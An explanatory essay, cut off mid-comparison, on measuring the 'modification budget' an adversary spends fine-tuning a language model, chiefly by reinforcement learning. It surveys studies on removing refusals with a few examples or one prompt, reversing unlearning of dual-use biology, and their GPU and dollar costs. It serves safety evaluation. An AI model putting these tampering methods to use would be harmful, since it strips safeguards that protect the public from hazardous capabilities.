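# How to state a modification budget when a language model is fine-tuned by reinforcement learning

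## Modification budgets and how reinforcement-learning fine-tuning works

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its output depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by pretraining the model on an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller amount of chosen material so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Anyone with the right access can fine-tune the model further, which complicates testing for dangerous capabilities, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. A model can fail to show such a capability when tested on the day of its release, then show it a week later after someone else has trained it a little more.

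Evaluators therefore often define a dangerous capability as what a model can do after someone has modified it within a stated budget. The *modification budget* is the resources that the evaluators assume an adversary will spend on changing the model before they judge its capabilities: computing time, data, skilled labour, or the money to buy them. As a formula:

$$C(M,b)=\max_{m\,:\,\mathrm{cost}(m)\,\le\, b} S\big(m(M)\big)$$

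Here $M$ is the model, $m$ is one possible modification (a particular fine-tuning run, say), $m(M)$ is the resulting model, $S$ is the score on a test of the capability, $\mathrm{cost}(m)$ is the cost of the modification and $b$ is the budget. The evaluators call the model dangerous if $C(M,b)$ reaches a threshold they have chosen. Increasing the budget cannot lower $C$, since every modification possible under the smaller budget is still possible under the larger one. Experiments give only a lower bound on $C$, because nobody can try every modification.

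In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) informally define a model as exhibiting a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and as possessing it if some reasonable prompt brings out such responses. They note that this leaves out capabilities that a user with access to the weights or to fine-tuning could easily bring out by training. Adding a modification budget to the definition covers those capabilities, but requires choosing a number and a unit for the budget.

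### One case, several verdicts

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to erase particular knowledge, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta has published. They tested it on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on dual-use biology, where guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 70%, and the best of the eight methods lowered the score to 26%. The researchers then attacked the model's weights and internal activations, and the most effective attack brought the score back to 66%. They report that a person can undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights. A model that seems ignorant when the budget is zero steps can therefore regain the knowledge when the budget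 is 16.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text from which they had removed the dangerous biology. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. An evaluator who allows the adversary 1,000 steps would pass these models and fail the unlearned one.

Steps are an odd unit for a budget, though, because anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run more, as O'Brien and colleagues remark. Their whole attack of 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, price eight hours on the slightly older H100 at under $36. At that rate the attack cost around $150, perhaps somewhat more on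 the newer chip. The experiment therefore shows that the filtered model withstood an adversary with about $150 of computing, but not whether it would withstand one with $5,000.

Measuring the budget in data gives yet another answer. The attack text came from the WMDP team, which reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and evaluations together. O'Brien and colleagues infer that good training material might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, and more if the information is truly hazardous. By this measure, their test was generous to the attacker, who got an expensive collection for free.

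Evaluators also have to decide what counts toward the budget. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of their defences held when an attacker fine-tuned the model and also gave it a passage containing the answer. Wei and colleagues distinguish computing used to improve a system before use (adaptation-time) from computing used while it works on its target (deployment-time). With eight GPU-hours, they raised a hacking agent's success on a set of practice security puzzles by more than 40% relative to its baseline. However, the best method was to let the model rewrite its own instructions after each failed try. This uses deployment-time computing and changes no weights, so the result doesn't show what eight GPU-hours of fine-tuning can achieve. Lawmakers have also had to choose a unit for measuring modification. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed, would have extended its rules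 to modified versions of a covered model if the fine-tuning stayed within a threshold of computing power.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies written demonstrations, and each weight update makes the demonstrated text a little more probable. A demonstration is often a prompt with a good answer, but it can also be plain text, as it was for O'Brien and colleagues.

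The usual units for such a run convert into one another. The number of examples times their average length times the number of passes through the set gives the number of tokens the model trains on. The number of examples seen, counting repeats, divided by the number in each update gives the number of steps. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 documents, went through them twice and trained on 305 million tokens, or about 6,200 tokens per document. For a given model, each token takes roughly the same amount of computing. A count of examples therefore serves well enough as a budget here, because somebody who knows how many demonstrations the adversary has, and how long they are, can work out most of the other quantities.

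Fine-tuning on demonstrations assumes that the demonstrations are good. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single high-quality demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On multiple-choice questions it took a few hundred. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance stayed well below its full level no matter how many the researchers supplied.

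### One cycle of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model needs no demonstrations to imitate. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a paid service the company has run for customers, illustrates these parts with a harmless example.

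The trainer begins with a *prompt*, which is one task for the model. In OpenAI's example, the prompt is a question from a security questionnaire about whether the company has a dedicated security team. The model then produces several *rollouts*, each a complete attempt at the prompt, including any reasoning and tool use. A *grader*, which can be a program, another model or a person, gives each rollout a numerical score, the *reward*. In the example, half of the reward depends on whether the model chose the right label (yes, no or needs review), and half on a second model's rating of the explanation between 0 and 1. An answer with the right label and an explanation rated 0.75 earns 0.875. The dataset contains reference answers, but only the grader uses them. The training program then updates the weights and repeats the cycle with new prompts or another pass through the old ones.

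OpenAI calls its updates policy-gradient updates. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model considered as a rule for choosing what to write.) The guide does not spell out the arithmetic, but a common version is group-relative: it compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. In simplified form:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{KG}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_i), \qquad A_{ij}=\frac{r_{ij}-\bar r_i}{s_i}$$

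The symbols are:

- $\theta$ is the model's weights, and the arrow means that the right-hand side replaces them.
- $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far each update moves the weights.
- $K$ is the number of prompts in this step, and $x_i$ is the $i$-th of them.
- $G$ is the group size, the number of rollouts for each prompt, and $y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th rollout for prompt $x_i$.
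- $\pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model, with its present weights, writes that rollout in answer to that prompt. Its logarithm is a sum over the tokens the model wrote; trainers normally leave out text that came back from a tool.
- $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights so as to raise that logarithm fastest.
- $r_{ij}$ is the reward of the rollout, $\bar r_i$ is the average reward in its group and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.
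- $A_{ij}$ is the advantage: how much better or worse this rollout did than its group, in units of the group's spread.

A rollout with a reward above its group's average has a positive advantage, and the update makes it more probable, while below-average rollouts become less probable. Suppose one of four rollouts succeeds with reward 1 and the other three fail with reward 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four fail or all four succeed, every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, although the trainer has still generated and graded four rollouts. Implementations add a tiny constant to $s_i$ to avoid dividing by zero. The full method, GRPO, also limits how far a single update can go and penalises drift from the starting model.

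Consistent with this arithmetic, OpenAI tells customers that its service does not help on tasks where the model always gets the minimum or always the maximum score, and that it cannot improve a model with a 0% success rate.

If every $A_{ij}$ is set to 1 and each rollout is replaced by a demonstration, the formula becomes the update for supervised fine-tuning. For a budget, the main difference is where $y$ comes from. In supervised fine-tuning, somebody has to write or buy it, while in reinforcement learning the model generates it, which requires computing and grading. Some methods fall between the two. Wei and colleagues let their agent attempt 54 practice puzzles, then ran supervised fine-tuning on the 33 successful attempts. The resulting model did better than the original on unseen puzzles, at least after a moderate number of training passes. With more passes, its attempts became less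 varied and it gained less from repeated tries.

The change in where $y$ comes from also changes what a training step contains. In one step of a real job, whose log OpenAI reproduces, the model wrote about 500 answers and used 1.7 million reasoning tokens. A step in the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues covered around 30,000 tokens. The password experiments show a similar gap. When Greenblatt and colleagues had only scores and no demonstrations, one of their methods generated and graded 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, 32,000 in all, to get the kind of recovery that a single good demonstration often achieved. They did not look for the smallest number that would work. The method still failed on mathematics problems when the locked model started out too weak to find correct solutions by chance.

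### Refusal removal and capability gain

An adversary may fine-tune a model for *refusal removal*, which makes it comply with requests it was trained to decline, or for *capability gain*, which makes it better at a task, not just willing to try it. The two can require vastly different amounts of training. Refusal removal can require very little. Che and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which ten training examples were enough to break the refusals of GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's main models.

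The clearest attempt to separate the two comes from OpenAI. Before the company published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, acted as a well-equipped adversary and fine-tuned the larger model, mostly by reinforcement learning. They assumed the adversary had technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data, and a budget of up to seven figures in dollars of GPU time. Training the model not to refuse brought its refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0% without lowering its scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

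Capability was harder to change. Scores rose substantially on many biology tests. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, and after training it scored above the human expert baseline. But Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the lost refusals and a web-browsing tool, and the model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. Training on 264 practice challenges improved results on professional-level challenges by a margin within the confidence intervals, and in simulated networks every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The model had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning, and its failures were mostly general, such as bad time management and clumsy use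 of tools.

Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a better-prepared adversary might get further. Their employer also considered the results when deciding to release the model, which is a reason for outsiders to repeat the work. The method is still worth copying because they report results for a version of the model with only the refusals removed alongside results for the version trained for the domain. Without that comparison, an evaluator would count every lost refusal as a new skill.

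Raising the biology score of Che and colleagues' unlearned models from 26% to 66% looks like a capability gain, but it took only a handful of steps, as one would expect for refusal removal, probably because the models still had the knowledge. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues had little knowledge to recover, and 10,000 steps were not enough. The effect of a given budget therefore depends on whether training has to uncover an existing capability or teach a new one.

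### Holding the weights or renting the training

Che and colleagues write that a model is exposed to this sort of tampering when the developer publishes the weights, when someone leaks them, or when the developer offers fine-tuning through an API, which lets customers send jobs to the developer's machines.

An adversary who holds the weights can train on any data with any grader for as long as his money lasts, and the developer cannot recall the copy. But he has to supply everything himself, and reinforcement learning is harder to get right than supervised fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues tried PPO, a well-known policy-gradient method, and found it difficult to get working. Wallace and colleagues assume an adversary who already has strong reinforcement-learning infrastructure, and he would still have to pay for GPU time.

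Customers of a reinforcement fine-tuning service need none of this. They upload prompts, define a grader, pay for the run and accept the provider's limits. OpenAI offers the method only on o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025, and only with graders that fit its system. It automatically screens the training data before a job can start. When the job ends, it tests the model in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. The weights stay on OpenAI's machines. By June 2026 the company had closed its fine-tuning platform to new users and was winding it down, though existing customers could still create jobs for some months.

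For this second adversary, the main constraint may be whether the provider accepts the fine-tuning job, which a budget in dollars doesn't measure. The provider's checks can also fail. GPT-3.5 lost its refusals after fine-tuning on ten examples, and that job had to go through OpenAI because the model's weights had never been published.

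## Why the number of training examples no longer measures the budget

The number of training examples is an adequate measure of the budget for supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it leaves out most of the resources the adversary uses. The examples in reinforcement learning are only prompts, and the adversary decides how many attempts the model makes at each one.

### Counting rollouts

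Let $P$ be the number of distinct prompts, $E$ the number of passes and $G$, as before, the group size. One pass produces $P \times G$ rollouts, so the whole run produces

$$N = P \times E \times G$$

If the average rollout is $L$ tokens long, the model writes $N \times L$ tokens during training.

An adversary who makes 10 passes over 200 prompts and samples 16 rollouts per prompt on each pass generates 200 × 10 × 16 = 32,000 rollouts. At 4,000 tokens each, which is plausible for a model that reasons at length before answering, the rollouts total 128 million tokens. Ten passes over 200 written demonstrations of the same length would cover 8 million tokens, repeating the same 800,000 on each pass. The reinforcement-learning run trains on 16 times as much text, all of which the model has to generate first.

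The number of prompts only partly determines the number of rollouts. One prompt with 2,000 passes and 16 rollouts per pass gives 32,000 rollouts, as do 4,000 prompts with one pass and 8 rollouts each. If two adversaries both report "200 examples", one might generate 800 rollouts, using one pass and 4 rollouts per prompt, while the other generates 640,000, using 50 passes and 64 rollouts per prompt in each pass.

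OpenAI advises customers of its reinforcement fine-tuning service to start with several dozen to a few hundred examples before preparing a larger set, and accepts at most 50,000 in a training file. These are counts of prompts, so a hundred examples can easily lead to thousands of rollouts.

### Training on a single prompt

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, tested how small $P$ can be. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, and gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. Before training, the model solved 36.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and averaged 17.6% over six mathematics benchmarks. Training on one geometry problem raised these scores to 73.6% and 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that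 one, raised them to 73.6% and 35.9%, and training on a different set of 7,500 raised the average to 36.7%.

The computing did not shrink with the dataset. Each of their steps used 128 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt, or 1,024 rollouts, and when they had only one problem they copied it until it filled the 128 places. The run on one problem and the run on 7,500 both reached their best average at step 2,000, the last step. Both therefore used about 2 million rollouts:

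- one prompt × 256,000 passes × 8 rollouts = 2,048,000
- 7,500 prompts × about 34 passes × 8 rollouts = 2,048,000

That is 64 times as many as in the 32,000-rollout example. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training on one example doesn't save computation and may need more of it.

The researchers also used rollouts to choose the problem. They trained the model for 500 steps on all 1,209 problems and ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during training. At 1,024 rollouts a step, this search took about half a million rollouts. An adversary could probably skip it, because 12 of the 14 problems that the researchers tried one at a time, including some ranked near the bottom, raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. The other two still raised it by 18 and 9 points, although the model almost never earned a reward on them because one had a wrong reference answer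 and the other was too difficult.

Results on other models were more mixed. The table gives average scores over the six benchmarks, in percent. The single prompt is an algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail.

| Model | Before training | 1 prompt | 1,209 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (general-purpose) | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
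| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |

Training on one prompt nearly matched training on the full set for the models built for mathematics, but it fell well short for the general-purpose Qwen model, where 16 prompts recovered most of the difference (21.0). The DeepSeek model, which had already been trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, began to get worse after about 100 steps on a single prompt but kept improving for longer on 4 or 16. Extra prompts therefore seem to improve stability and performance somewhat. Wang and colleagues trained only on mathematics and on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for coding or larger models.

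Removing refusals can take just as few examples. Microsoft researchers reported in February 2026 that a single prompt was enough in fifteen models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. An evaluator who limits the adversary to 100 examples therefore rules out very little.

### Training steps fail too

A reinforcement-learning step can contain far more work than a supervised one, so the number of steps is also a poor measure of the budget, even though it grows with the length of the run. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against attacks that use reinforcement learning to strip a model of its safeguards. It also reports the compute time of the attacks run to test that defence, in hours on one Nvidia H200 chip. The last column is calculated by division.

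| Model | 100 reinforcement-learning steps | 500 supervised steps | Cost of one reinforcement step, in supervised steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B | 1.33 | 1.00 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-7B | 1.67 | 1.50 | 5.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 1.83 | 1.83 | 5.0 |

Under a limit of 100 steps, this adversary could finish the reinforcement-learning attack but only a fifth of the supervised one, even though the two require about the same amount of computing. The limit would also fail to prevent the more serious attack. Feng and colleagues report that, with a similar amount of computing, reinforcement learning removed refusals more effectively and did less damage to the models' general abilities.

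The ratio of five to seven is specific to these runs. The 32,000-rollout example could take 100 steps, with 20 prompts and 320 rollouts per step, or 10 steps, with 200 prompts and 3,200 rollouts per step. The model generates 128 million tokens either way. Doubling the length of the rollouts would double the number of tokens without changing the number of steps.

Researchers do not agree on what a step is. Wang and colleagues count each round of sampling as one step but update the weights eight times per round, so their 2,000 steps contain 16,000 updates.

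Step counts are an unreliable measure of the budget in supervised fine-tuning too, as the older attacks in Feng and colleagues' cost table illustrate. One study's 195 steps took 1.08 hours on an A800 chip, and another's 2,000 steps took 0.38 hours on an A100. The second study used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Each step in the first study took nearly 30 times as long, though part of that gap may come from differences in the models and the batches.

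### How much the grader can teach

The number of rollouts tracks compute far better than the number of prompts or steps does. But it does not measure how much the model could have learned, because the grader returns so little information about each rollout.

Suppose the grader only passes or fails a rollout. If a rollout passes with probability $p$, the average information in the verdict, in bits, is

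$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\le 1$$

A pass/fail verdict carries one bit only when passing and failing are equally likely. It carries 0.47 bits when the probability of passing is $p = 0.1$, and 0.08 bits when $p = 0.01$. The example run therefore receives at most 32,000 bits from its grader, or 4 kilobytes, which is about two pages of plain text. If the starting weights, the prompts and every random draw are fixed, the 32,000 verdicts determine the final weights, so training can end in at most $2^{32{,}000}$ different models. A grader with five possible scores would raise the limit to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits per rollout, or about 9 kilobytes for the run.

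Demonstrations carry far more information than grades. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a rough figure of about 3 bits per token for pretraining, based on estimates of GPT-4's size and training data. At that rate, a 4,000-token demonstration holds 12,000 bits, and three of them hold more than the grader returns in the entire example run. The real gap is somewhat smaller because the model being fine-tuned can already predict much of a demonstration, but it would have to be thousands of times smaller to matter.

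The argument became widely known through Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a post on when LoRA can match full fine-tuning. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) credits it to John Schulman of that company and repeats his estimate that 10,000 math problems with 32 samples each supply no more than about 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA add-on for Llama-3.1-8B has plenty of room for that, with about 3 million parameters. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a summary that shares the original's title, applies the same reasoning to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million rollouts, and gives a ceiling of under 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. Lu (2025), in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?*, refers to a similar argument by Yingru Li. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a popular training library, presents the ceiling as an estimate of "roughly ~1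 bit" per rollout, which is too high when the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even when the add-on was very small, as the argument predicts. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) went further with a method called TinyLoRA. Its updates often took up less than 1 kilobyte and still came close to full fine-tuning, though only with reinforcement learning and only on large models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used TinyLoRA, which can shrink an update to a single trainable number, to calculate guarantees about performance on unseen tasks. The guarantees are tighter for tiny updates because these have little room to memorise the training tasks. These results show that a small update is enough, but they don't measure how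 many bits the model took from the grader.

The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* comes closer to testing the count itself. It describes a small experiment of 60 training runs with three learning methods, where the task was to memorise a random number between 1 and some maximum. Supervised learning, which reveals the number, should need the same number of episodes whatever the maximum, while learning from "right" or "wrong" should need a number proportional to the maximum. The post reports that this prediction held. The task also shows that a "right" or "wrong" answer can carry far less than its maximum of one bit. Identifying a number between 1 and 1,024 takes ten bits, so ten well-chosen yes/no questions would do. Someone who can only guess a number and hear "right" or "wrong" needs about 512 guesses on average, because nearly every answer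 is the expected "wrong" and so carries little information.

When the grader checks answers against a key, there is a second and often lower ceiling, because the verdicts cannot contain more information than the key. The reference answer to Wang and colleagues' sail problem is 12.8, and a three-digit number takes about ten bits to specify. Even a million verdicts on that problem can therefore give the model only about ten bits of new information about mathematics. If the 200 prompts in the example run had answers of that size, the key would hold 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, well below the 4 kilobytes that the rollout count permits. The number of prompts therefore still limits how much an answer key can teach. This second ceiling does not apply in the same way when the grader is a person or a large model, because no short key can replace their judgement.

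Neither ceiling covers information that enters by other routes, such as the text of the prompts. If the model can search the web or run code during a rollout, the results influence what it writes next, and training can reinforce answers that depend on them. A grader that scores every stage of a solution also returns more than one bit per rollout. But an adversary with only a pass/fail grader and no tools is severely limited. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 150 million distinct tokens of text, or some 450 million bits at 3 bits per token, and did not restore the missing biology knowledge. The grader in the example run supplies about 1/14,000 as many bits.

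### What the run can draw out of the model

Training on the sail problem doubled the model's average score, but ten bits are too few to teach a model competition mathematics. The likely explanation is that most of the ability was already in the model and that training made the model use it more reliably.

Wang and colleagues provide good evidence for this. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model often failed to put its final answer in the required format, so the scoring program missed it. When the researchers rewarded any readable final answer, right or wrong, on the 1,209 problems, the average score rose from 17.6% to 28.7%. Rewarding only correct answers on the same problems raised it to 35.9%, so about 60% of the gain required no information about which answers were right. Training for 20 steps with no reward, using only a term that encourages varied output, raised the MATH500 score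 from 36.0% to 63.4%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, putting the sail problem and a worked solution into the prompt raised the MATH500 score from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. Reinforcement learning on the same problem raised it to 79.2%.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, went further and replaced the grader with a coin toss. They prove that such a reward carries no information about correctness:

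$$I(R_t;\,C_t \mid H_t, X_t)=0$$

Here $R_t$ is the random reward, $C_t$ indicates whether the rollout was in fact correct, $X_t$ is the prompt and $H_t$ is the training history so far. The reward provides no information about whether the rollout was correct. If the model still improves, the improvement must come from something other than the grader.

They applied this to OLMo-2-1124-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published copies saved at many points during its training, and measured accuracy on synthetic arithmetic word problems after 500 steps. The results depended on the age of the copy:

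- **Early in pretraining** (34 billion tokens), the model gained 0.4 points on average from correct rewards and 0.5 from random ones.
- **At the end of pretraining** (3,896 billion tokens), it started from 2.5% and gained 79.5 points from correct rewards, but only 4.3 from random ones.
- **Slightly later**, after 5 billion more tokens of a curated and more task-focused mixture, it started from 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards.

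Four of the eight random-reward runs in the last group reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, while the others did much worse. An adversary could run all eight and keep the best, which would be about 64 points better than the model he started with. Choosing one run out of eight after seeing the results takes three bits of information. He could not count on such a gain, however. Across twelve copies from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points.

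Mao and colleagues suggest that random updates sometimes strengthen useful behaviour that the prompt has already brought out. In one experiment they replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run got above 23%. They concede that the mechanism may be superficial. For instance, the model may just learn to produce correct responses more consistently. This hardly matters for a modification budget, because an adversary benefits from consistency whatever its source.

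They define a model's *reachability* as the highest expected performance that a given family of training procedures can achieve within a given training budget. This is close to the capability $C(M,b)$ of a modified model, except that it averages over random variation between runs. Two of their OLMo copies each scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems. After the same 500 steps with correct rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. An evaluator who knew only the starting score and the budget would have predicted the same result for both.

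## The compute spent on rollouts and weight updates

The adversary who turns 200 prompts into 32,000 rollouts needs machines to read the prompts, write the answers and update the weights. The cost of one run is

$$C = N\times\big(A\,a + L\,b + (A+L)\,u + g + e\big)$$

$N$ is the number of rollouts and $L$ the number of tokens the model writes in each, as before. The other symbols are:

- $A$ is the number of tokens the model reads per rollout: the prompt, plus anything that tools send back.
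- $a$ is the cost of reading one token and $b$ the cost of writing one. (In the definition of capability, $b$ stood for the budget.)
- $u$ is the cost of training on one token. It applies to $A + L$ because the update runs the whole transcript through the model again.
- $g$ is the cost of grading one rollout, and $e$ the cost of running the environment once.

The formula covers one run that works. Failed runs and trial settings cost extra.

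### Pricing the example run

Dividing a real run's total GPU-hours by its number of rollouts gives a realistic estimate of the compute per rollout, because the total includes waiting and inefficiency. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model with published weights, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each of their 200 steps used 512 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 1.6 million rollouts. They fitted scores against both GPU-hours and steps, and comparing the two fits suggests that the run used roughly 4,000 GPU-hours, give or take 25%. That is about 9 GPU-seconds per rollout, so 32,000 rollouts would take about 78 GPU-hours.

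Other runs suggest this is a sensible figure for a model of this size. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's GB200, a newer chip than the H100. The first 1,000 steps, of 768 rollouts each, took about 1,500 GPU-hours, or 7 GPU-seconds per rollout. They also report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model, took 100,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips for 5.3 million rollouts, or 68 GPU-seconds each. At that rate, the example run would take about 600 GPU-hours.

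The split of the 78 hours between the terms depends on how much of the hardware each one uses. Khatri and colleagues assigned 64 of their 80 GPUs to generating rollouts and 16 to updating weights. The table below applies the same four-to-one split to Qwen3-14B, assuming 500-token prompts and 4,000-token answers. The dollar column uses $3.39 per GPU-hour.

| Term | Million tokens | GPU-hours per million | GPU-hours | Dollars |
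|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, $A\,a$ | 16 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Writing, $L\,b$ | 128 | 0.48 | 61.4 | 208 |
| Updating, $(A+L)\,u$ | 144 | 0.11 | 15.8 | 54 |
| Total | | | 78 | 264 |

The updating rate has some independent support. In their biology attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained on 305 million tokens in 34 GPU-hours, also 0.11 GPU-hours per million. The match is partly luck, since their model was half the size and their chip was newer. The reading rate is a third of the updating rate because training on a token takes about three times as many operations as reading it. Grading and the environment use almost no compute here, since a small program can compare an answer with a key.

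Writing the rollouts accounts for 79% of the total. Doubling the length of the answers would nearly double the cost, while doubling the length of the prompts would add about 3%. Supervised fine-tuning has no writing step, so ten passes over 200 demonstrations of the same length would take about one GPU-hour, or $3. The reinforcement-learning run costs about 80 times as much, because sampling 16 rollouts per prompt multiplies the cost by 16 and writing the text before training on it multiplies the cost by about 5.

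### Rental prices

The $3.39 is one aggregator's market median, which Narahari (2026) cites in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*. He writes for Akash, which rents out GPUs. He puts most on-demand rates for a single H100 between $2 and $7 an hour, with interruptible capacity sometimes below $2. The example run would cost between $156 and $545 at most providers. At the $12.29 that GPUPriceBook's *Cheapest H100 rental in 2026* (2026) lists for Microsoft's Azure, it would cost about $960.

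The sources differ on individual prices and on whether prices are rising or falling. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) gives $6.98 for Azure, little more than half of GPUPriceBook's figure. GPUPriceBook reported in June 2026 that an H100 had never been cheaper to rent. But according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and on-demand capacity had sold out. These two sources may describe different markets, and a low list price does not help an adversary if no GPU is available at that price. A budget in dollars should therefore state the hourly rate and the date.

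### Long rollouts with tools

A model that uses tools writes a little, waits for the tool's output, reads it and writes again. If the server starts afresh at every turn, it has to read the whole conversation so far each time. Suppose a rollout has $T$ turns, the first prompt has $A_0$ tokens, the model writes $w$ tokens per turn and each tool call returns $o$ tokens. The number of tokens read over the whole rollout is

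$$A = T A_0 + \frac{T(T-1)}{2}\,(w+o)$$

The number of tokens the model reads grows with the square of the number of turns, because it rereads the whole context at each turn. With 40 turns, a 2,000-token prompt, and 500 tokens written and 1,500 returned per turn, the model writes 20,000 tokens but reads 1.64 million.

Servers can avoid most of this rereading by caching the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. The model then reads only the new text, which is 60,500 tokens per rollout. The update also needs only one pass over the finished transcript of 80,500 tokens, so the $A$ in the updating term should count each token once, even when the sampler reads it 40 times. The table gives the GPU-hours for 32,000 such rollouts at the same token rates.

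| | Example run | 40 turns, no caching | 40 turns, full caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.6 | 2,099 | 77 |
| Writing | 61 | 307 | 307 |
| Updating | 16 | 283 | 283 |
| Total | 78 | 2,690 | 668 |
| Cost at $3.39 an hour | $264 | $9,100 | $2,260 |

Without caching, reading takes 78% of the compute. With perfect caching, writing and updating take nearly equal amounts. Real systems fall between these cases, because a cache takes up GPU memory while the tool runs and the server may have to discard it. About 73% of the transcript is tool output, which the model has to process during the update even though it does not learn to write it, so updating takes more compute than one might expect. The estimate is somewhat low, since each token takes more compute to process in a long context than in a short one.

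Tool calls also add time. If each of the 40 calls takes 5 seconds, each rollout waits 200 seconds, and 32,000 rollouts wait about 1,800 hours in total. A GPU can work on other rollouts in the meantime, so little of this waiting needs to add to the GPU hours. But if all 64 rollouts in a batch wait at the same time, the GPUs sit idle for about 28 hours over the whole run.

### GPU-hours, operations and dollars

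Researchers also measure compute in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a chip performs. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to read or write a token, and about six to train on it. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the example run needs about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations for sampling and 12 × 10¹⁸ for updating. Updating therefore accounts for 75% of the operations but only 20% of the GPU-hours.

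The difference arises because sampling uses little of the chip's capacity. For each new token, the GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory and then do a modest amount of arithmetic. Memory speed limits how fast this can go, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Serving many rollouts together lets them share each fetch, but some finish early and leave gaps in the batch. In training, the text already exists, so the GPU can process thousands of tokens at once. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. By the estimates above, the example run uses about 2% of that capacity while sampling and about 21% while updating.

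The choice of unit can reverse the order of two runs. Compare the example run with a supervised run on 200 million tokens, using the same model:

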